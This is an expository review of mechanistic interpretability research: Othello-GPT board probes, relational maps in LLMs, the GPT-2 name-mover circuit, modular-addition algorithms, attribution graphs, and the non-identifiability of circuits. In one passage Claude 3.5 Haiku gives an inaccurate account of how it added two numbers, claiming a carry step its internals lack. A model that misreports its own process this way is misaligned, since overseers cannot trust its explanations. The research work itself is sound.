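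Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers, tiny by 2026 standards. Its 60 tokens stand for the 60 squares on which players can place a disc. It received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", and learned to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or the layout of the board, and its vectors for neighbouring squares started out random. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 110,000 games from human championships.

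The network trained on random games gave the highest probability to a legal move 99.99% of the time in games it hadn't seen. The championship version did so about 95% of the time, and an untrained network about 7%. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and therefore a quarter of all possible games. Its top predictions were still legal 99.98% of the time. This rules out simple recall of whole games, but the network might still have used one of many rules of thumb.

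The next step was to train probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its low error rate on the trained networks is unlikely to come from the probe itself computing the board from the moves.

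To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also used unedited activations from earlier moves and partly undid the change. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in every layer from a chosen one to the last, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

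Over 1,000 edits to boards that can occur in play, the network's predictions after the edit averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions judged by the same edited boards. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that can't occur in any legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These impossible boards are stronger evidence because the network can't have stored the right moves for them during training. It must have computed the moves from the edited activations.

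Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares mattered for a prediction. They changed each square in turn and recorded how the probability of the predicted move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, presumably because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

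### Later work on Othello-GPT

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents the board linearly, correcting Li and colleagues' conclusion that the representation was essentially nonlinear. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine" and "yours", compared with about 75% with "black" and "white".

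Steering then worked as well as the more complicated edits. Adding one direction per layer to turn a disc from "yours" into "mine" left 0.10 errors per board, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02. Without an edit, both figures were about 2.7. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the labels "mine" and "yours" better than black and white.

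Researchers have worked out part of how the network computes the board. A square is empty if nobody has played on it, and attention heads in the first layer tell later positions which squares have been played. A probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares 76.8% of the time before this step and 98.9% after it. How the network keeps track of colours is less clear. It also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and altering that information changes its predictions, but with only eight layers it can't update the board one move at a time over a 60-move game.

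The most important qualification is that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. The board should appear first if the network uses it to work out the legal moves. The moves came first more often as the board filled up, and this still happened when Nanda and colleagues required only the squares that made the moves legal to be correct. The network may use a shortcut here, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing the encoded board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The board therefore affects the predictions throughout the game, but other things probably do too.

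Other studies support the basic finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same linear encoding, even in a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board. The finding is therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network, although similar features alone don't show that every model uses them to choose moves.

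### Cognitive maps in large language models

Othello-GPT was trained for one game with fixed rules, whereas a language model has to keep track of whatever a new text describes. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, October 2026) examined how ordinary language models do this. In psychology, a cognitive map is an internal representation of how things are related, which an animal can use to find new routes or draw new conclusions.

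Each task gave a model two statements about three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and then a question about how they were related. The 14 versions included family trees, comparisons of age or height, gene networks and equal variables. Qin and colleagues tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion weights. Models with more than about ten billion weights could generally infer relationships that the text didn't state, such as that Alice is Carol's grandmother. They could still do so when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

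The two statements can affect the answer only through the activations at those positions in the text. Qin and colleagues recorded these activations for different texts, combined parts of the recordings into a "mosaic", and had the model answer questions with the mosaic in place of its own activations. The hypotheses about how the model stores relationships predicted different answers.

One experiment used a text about Alice, her daughter Beth and her granddaughter Carol, and another about Daisy, her daughter Eve and her granddaughter Fiona. The activations at the first "Beth" in the first text were replaced with those for "Eve" from the second. If the model attaches the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve's name, it should still answer that Eve's mother is Daisy. Instead, it answered Alice and treated Carol as Eve's daughter, which put Eve in Beth's place in the family. This suggests that the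 model represents the family's structure separately from the names and then links each name to a place in it.

The model appears to link a name to its role by addition. If the activations for a name are roughly a vector for the name plus a vector for its role, subtracting Daisy's activations as a grandmother from her activations as a granddaughter should cancel the name and leave the difference between the roles. Qin and colleagues added this difference to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's. The model then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles. Unlike the push on the peg, this vector came from activations that the model produces when it reads ordinary text.

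### Pairwise links or one global map

A model could store each stated family link separately and combine the links when a question requires it. Or it could give each person a location in one global map as it reads, so that the relationship between Alice and Carol is already available from their locations.

Qin and colleagues used two texts that differed only in the first link. Beth is Alice's daughter in the first text and Alice's mother in the second. In both, Carol is Beth's daughter, so she is Alice's granddaughter in the first and Alice's sister in the second. The researchers replaced the first text's activations, from its second "has daughter" up to "Carol", with those from the second text. If these activations hold only the link between Beth and Carol, the replacement should change nothing, because that link is the same in both texts. If they hold Carol's location in a global map, Carol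 should become Alice's sister.

The models mostly still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter, and the results were similar across tasks and models. The models therefore seem to store mainly pairwise links and combine them only when they reach the question. There were exceptions, especially in family trees. When the researchers swapped the two texts, some answers from Gemma 3 27B, the model they examined most closely, matched a global map, while others from the same mosaic matched pairwise links. The model may hold both kinds of information, and Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which one it uses. Because the tasks involved only three people and two links, they also don't show how the models would store a larger network.

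### Implanted false memories

The last experiments concerned the keys and values, which affect which parts of the earlier text attention heads attend to and what they retrieve from it. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model would have to use the name "Beth" to find Beth's role, then find her mother's role, then use that role to find the name "Alice".

Qin and colleagues erased information about names from as many keys and values as they could by replacing them with averages over texts with different names. In Gemma 3 27B, the answers stayed largely intact when only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were left unreplaced. Some of these appeared to lead from names to roles and others from roles to names.

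The researchers then replaced the values that led from Alice's role to the name "Alice" with the corresponding values for "Daisy". The model still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but when asked for Beth's mother, it answered Daisy, which contradicts the first answer. The edit changed lookups in only one direction, as one would expect if the model uses separate keys and values to look up a role from a name and a name from a role.

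This is strong evidence that the edited values affect the answer in the way the hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't show that the model needs the 200 remaining keys and values to retrieve names. At some stages of the erasure, the keys and values the researchers had removed could also support correct answers on their own, so Qin and colleagues describe the ones they found as sufficient but not necessary.

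## Three tasks traced from input to output

The experiments on Othello-GPT and on family trees showed that networks use certain internal states, but they left out many of the steps before and after those states. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how the models do it. Researchers have come closest to closing this gap for a few narrow tasks, such as choosing between two names and adding two numbers.

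### Choosing between two names

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bottle of milk to" is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, so the task is called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does it. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

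They used sentences made from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and compared the logits of the two names. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If two logits differ by d, the token with the higher logit is e^d times as probable as the other. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit that was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 35 in probability. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because the model had to produce the name and any other word counted as an error.

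A simple algorithm is enough for the task:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small does this with several groups of attention heads, which act at different positions in the sentence.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal to the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads produce the same signal indirectly. An earlier head copies information about the first "John" to the next token, "and". At the second "John", an induction head attends to this "and" because it follows an earlier "John". Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, but here their output indicates the position of the first "John".

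At the last token, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up the signal. They pass it to the queries of three name-mover heads, which also act at "to". Each name-mover head raises the logit of whichever earlier name it attends to. The signal steers these heads away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and make "Mary" the more likely of the two names.

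There are also two negative name-mover heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model avoid confident mistakes, which training penalizes heavily.

### How the researchers found and tested the circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. They took the replacement activations from similar sentences about three unrelated people. They first found the name-mover heads, then the heads that affected the name-movers' queries, and so on.

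They also tested what each group of heads does. To check that name-mover heads copy names, they applied the heads' weights to the activations for many different names. The original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The researchers also tested whether the signal about the repeated name identifies the name itself or its position. They patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from sentences where the first occurrence of the name was somewhere else. This reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mainly pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

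The complete circuit has 26 heads. Most matter at only one token position, so the circuit uses just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. When Wang and colleagues replaced all attention-head outputs outside the circuit with averages and left the MLP layers running, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its original value, so the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour.

### Backup heads and other gaps

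When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup name-mover heads to the circuit. Some of them do quite different things when the name-mover heads are working. The backups probably exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to rely too much on any one part. Someone who tested the name-mover heads only by ablation would have concluded that they hardly matter.

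If the circuit were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have similar effects. This was true for heads that the researchers chose at random, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads for which the two logit differences diverged by up to 3.09. So the model has other ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out. (Researchers also disagree about how to score circuits.)

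The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by discarding repeated ones, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The researchers wrote passages with an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift of milk. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences. An extra sentence about John reduced the errors to 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

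"Interpretability in the Wild" doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or what most of the MLP layers contribute. The model could still do the task if it lost any single MLP layer after the first, but not if it lost all of them. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, some of the heads that directly affect the output don't attend to either name.

The circuit is now so well known that it is less useful for testing AI agents that analyse other models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the name-mover and S-inhibition heads when simply asked about them, although it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An agent that reports the right circuit may therefore have remembered it instead of finding it.

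### Modular addition as rotation

On a clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because the count starts again after 12. Modular addition works the same way for any number of hours, called the modulus. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right. This delayed improvement is an example of grokking, and a table of the training sums could not have produced it.

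The network represents each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. This angle corresponds to the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) on a circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around at 113 because 113 steps of size w make k full turns.

To add the angles, the network combines the sines and cosines of a and b using two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

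sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so this last step is only a weighted sum.

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113. For 50 + 80, that happens at c = 17, where the angle is 113w, or k full turns. Because 113 is prime, no other answer scores 1, but some come close. If k is 1, the score for c = 18 is cos(2π/113), or about 0.998.

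The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, mainly 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At c = 17, all five scores are 1. At c = 18, they are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five have equal weight, the totals are 5 for the right answer, 17, and about −2 for 18.

### Evidence for the rotation algorithm

The embedding step supplies the sines and cosines of a and b, the attention heads and MLP neurons combine them, and the output matrices compute the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula with only one value of k. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits.

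Nanda and colleagues then altered the network to match their explanation and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives right answers higher probability. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with values from the formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations that the output matrices read as sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
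| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five values of k from the logits also increased the loss a lot, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. So the parts of the computation that the explanation leaves out seem to be mostly noise. Few how-explanations of neural networks are this well supported.

The explanation also helps account for grokking. During training, the researchers measured how well the network would do with only the five values of k, and how well without them. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 passes. The rotation algorithm then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, but accuracy on new sums hardly changed during this time. It rose suddenly only when training removed the memorised answers. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, favours the rotation algorithm because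 it needs smaller weights than memorisation.

This doesn't explain why training selects particular values of k. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory for simple two-layer networks based on a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights favour some values over others. The analysis by Nanda and colleagues also took a lot of manual work, and their measures of progress apply only to this task.

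### The clock and the pizza

A similar network may add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same task with a modulus of 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy. The networks with ordinary attention used the rotation algorithm, called the Clock in the paper, and those with constant attention used a different algorithm, called the Pizza.

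The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4. Both pairs have a midpoint in the direction of 2. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, toward 8. So for every pair that adds up to 4, the midpoint lies on the line from 2 to 8. Each of the other sums has its own line, and a network can find the sum by finding which line the midpoint is closest to. The lines divide the clock face into slices, like a pizza.

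In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The angle w(a + b)/2 is half of what the network needs, and the first factor may be negative. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums are different. A Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles, in which different pairs are opposite each other. One such network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, and 91.4% when they left it with three.

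The extra factor also distinguishes the two algorithms. In the constant-attention network, the right answer's logit depended strongly on a − b, as it would under the Pizza algorithm. When only one circle was kept, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. Finding the angle w(a + b) inside a network would not have shown which algorithm it used, because both compute that angle.

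The difference seems to arise because the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes easy. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a network can compute from two ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention strength across many networks, there was a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock.

Only about 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Nobody had explained the others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm that the different solutions share. Such an algorithm could give one explanation of all these networks, but it would have to leave out the steps that distinguish a Clock from a Pizza.

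### Attribution graphs

Large language models have far too many neurons for this kind of manual analysis, and many of the neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for tracing how such a model produces one particular output:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Its dictionary elements are called features.
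2. Run the model on a prompt and replace its MLP layers with the transcoder. Add a correction wherever the two differ, and keep the attention patterns from the original run.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. This is its activation multiplied by a weight.
4. Draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, remove those with little influence, and group similar features together. The result is an attribution graph.
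5. Test the graph by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

The last step is necessary because the transcoder may reach the same output in a different way from the model. The corrections are themselves unexplained, so large ones leave gaps in the graph's explanation. Attribution graphs show what information attention heads move but not why they attend where they do. A graph of GPT-2 small choosing "Mary" would therefore miss the main function of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change what the name-mover heads attend to.

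The method gives its developers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so their published examples are not a representative sample.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which then activates features for sums ending in 5. The model combines the results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

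The features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" work like entries in a small lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs this intermediate step because a feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. A single feature that directly detected whether two digits add up to 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But these two sums contain the same four digits as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature's total input is the same for both pairs. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

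To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. This disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 and 9 in the last-digit path. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

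These results fit the parallel paths, but they don't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also requires a carry. A better test would be to insert features for a sum that doesn't require one, such as 1 + 2. A model that carries should then output 83, while one that combines an estimate near 92 with a final digit of 3 should output 93.

The model also uses its lookup features outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the model didn't just remember this citation. The researchers don't know how it recognises that a citation calls for addition.

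### The model's own account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the attribution graph has no carrying step. The researchers checked that the model had used the same features when it gave the answer in this conversation.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its training data contain many explanations by people who carry digits, so it can produce a similar explanation however it does the addition itself. It learned to add when training adjusted its weights to make its answers more accurate, and that process didn't require the model to be able to describe those weights.

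The model's account is partly right, since it does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. The graph is also incomplete, so it can't prove that the model never carries. But the example shows that a plausible explanation from a model is not good evidence about its internal process, because the model may only be reproducing a textbook explanation it learned in training.

### A bag of heuristics or a helix

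Other studies, which did not use transcoders, have reached different conclusions about how language models add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP neurons in the later layers compute the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the circuit to reproduce most of the model's performance.

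Many of these neurons follow simple rules. Given "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their small contributions add up to make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a single general algorithm nor memorise every answer.

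The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule. But an overlap on just over 60% of the relevant problems was enough to count as a match, so many of the matches may be rough. To check that the rules mattered, they disabled the neurons for one rule at a time and compared the model's accuracy on problems where that rule applied and problems where it didn't.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that there is a general algorithm after all. They studied three models, including two of the same ones, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. According to their analysis, these models represent a number a by its size together with its position on four circles:

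a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the paper calls a line combined with several circles a generalised helix. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit. On this circle, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Adding these angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. The two circles serve much the same purposes as the last-digit and approximate paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

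In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use that helix to produce the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching activations for the right first number into the model's run on a problem with a different one. The full activations raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34, and values calculated from the helix raised it by up to 7.21. A description with the same number of dimensions that captured as much variation in the activations as possible, but did not use circles, raised it by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

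This is good evidence that the models use the helix to add. The evidence that they use the Clock algorithm is weaker, because it relies heavily on finding a helix for the sum, and the Pizza algorithm would also produce the angles of a + b. The helix may also be an incomplete description of how the models represent numbers. It did worse than the description without circles on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations.

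| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Neurons | Directions in the residual stream | Features of a transcoder |
| How the model adds | Many simple rules each favour some answers | It rotates numbers on several circles | Parallel paths find the size and the last digit |
| Main intervention | Disable neurons that follow a rule | Replace activations with values from the helix | Suppress groups of features |

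The accounts overlap. A neuron that is active for every sum ending in 5 follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers, so one could describe it either as a rule or as part of a rotation. Ameisen and colleagues found features that resemble many of the heuristics, and they regard the helix as broadly consistent with their own results. But some of their features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, are hard to describe with waves. The main disagreement is whether the rules work independently or are parts of a single algorithm.

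### Later work on addition in language models

The features in an attribution graph may belong to the transcoder and not to the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) partly addresses this concern by finding similar features in the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some neurons track the last digit of a sum and others its tens digit. Others track remainders, such as whether the sum is odd or even, which the earlier work had not reported.

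The same family of models provides a second example of reuse. As *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a single mechanism for ordinary decimal addition to add months, weekdays and times of day. A separate circle for each would also have been natural, with 12 positions for the months and seven for the weekdays.

For longer numbers, a model has to write the answer in several pieces, and mistakes with carrying become more visible. If two digits add up to 7 and the column to their right passes on a carry, the answer should have an 8 in that position. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) interprets a 7 here as a lost carry, and a digit that is one too high as a carry the model made up. This assumes that the model adds the two digits correctly, which the researchers checked separately. They also trained probes to read the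 carry from the model's activations, although a probe alone can't show that the model uses this information.

A network can learn to represent carries explicitly if its training encourages it to. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model represents the incoming carry at the space and predicts the next digit from the same position. The carry values form a ring in its activations. According to the paper, this is consistent with the results on large language models, because nothing in their training data forced them to learn a systematic method of carrying.

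## When several explanations fit the same network

Nikankin and colleagues describe addition in language models as a bag of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as rotation, and both groups support their accounts with interventions. The two accounts may be partly compatible, but they raise a general problem, which is that two different explanations of the same network can both pass the usual tests.

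### Three criteria for circuits

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit such as the one GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, run with every head outside it ablated. F is the average logit difference between the right and wrong names, and C∖K is the circuit without the parts in a set K.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result for GPT-2 small, where F(M) = 3.56 |
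|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The difference between F(M) and F(C) is small | 0.46 |
| Completeness | For every set K of parts of C, the difference between F(C∖K) and F(M∖K) is small | Small for random sets, up to 3.09 for the worst sets found |
| Minimality | For every part v of C, there is a set K such that removing v from C∖K makes a large difference | At least 1% of F(M) for every head |

In the adding device with two gears that both record the carry, either gear can move the tens column. A circuit with only one of the gears is faithful, because it adds correctly, but it isn't complete. Removing that gear stops the circuit from carrying, while the whole device still carries with the other gear. A circuit with both gears is complete. It is also minimal, because each gear makes a difference once the other is removed.

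Faithfulness alone is a weak test of a circuit. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name-mover heads, and it was at least as faithful as the full one. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups of them, showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, while the full circuit passed these tests. But when the researchers searched for the worst possible sets, they found similarly large gaps between each circuit and the network. They could not check every set, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

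### Scores that depend on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on how researchers ablate everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections
- what value to substitute
- at which token positions
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
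- whether to change the circuit or the rest of the model

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Ablating a component changes the input to every later component, while ablating a connection changes the input to only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Information could therefore still pass between two heads in the circuit along a connection that isn't in their explanation.

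The substituted value can even change the task. An average preserves whatever all its inputs share. If researchers averaged activations over sentences in which one name always occurs twice, the averages would preserve the information that a name is repeated, so the circuit would not have to detect the repetition itself. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with three different names.

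Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes in method often produced very different scores, both for this circuit and for others. They conclude that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. The 87% that Wang and colleagues report therefore describes their circuit under one kind of ablation.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Many explanations of the same network may meet a single method's criteria. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively.

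Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers searched it in two directions.

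They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5.

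The researchers then started from an algorithm and looked for where the network might implement it. They tested two algorithms for XOR, using interchange interventions on groups of neurons. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

The result about placements is less surprising than the one about algorithms. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions does not necessarily establish where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the map between a network and an algorithm need not be unique.

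When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they left out the largest circuits. The median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

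Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though adding more than four gates made no further clear difference. A network with less spare capacity may therefore be easier to explain. Language models use the same weights for a huge number of tasks, but Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

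The counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. The search for circuits required faithfulness but not completeness or minimality, so a working circuit with one useless neuron added could count as a separate circuit. A network with spare neurons may also compute XOR in two places, in which case the right explanation includes both. The finding that two different algorithms both passed every interchange intervention is harder to dismiss. Choosing the smallest explanation might settle some cases, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

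### The cost of searching for circuits

Exhaustive searches are possible only in tiny networks. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, not counting MLP layers or token positions. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) on the computational complexity of circuit discovery, which suggests that the difficulty is intrinsic to the problem. If so, better software or faster computers will not remove it, and the answers to some questions about a network's circuits may be impossible to compute.

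Researchers therefore normally measure the effect of one component at a time and keep those with large effects. This shortcut can miss components that matter only in combination, such as the backup name-mover heads. It also doesn't show how many other circuits would have scored equally well.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

Causal abstraction relies on a rule, called an alignment map, for translating a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. If there is no limit on the map's complexity, the map itself can perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

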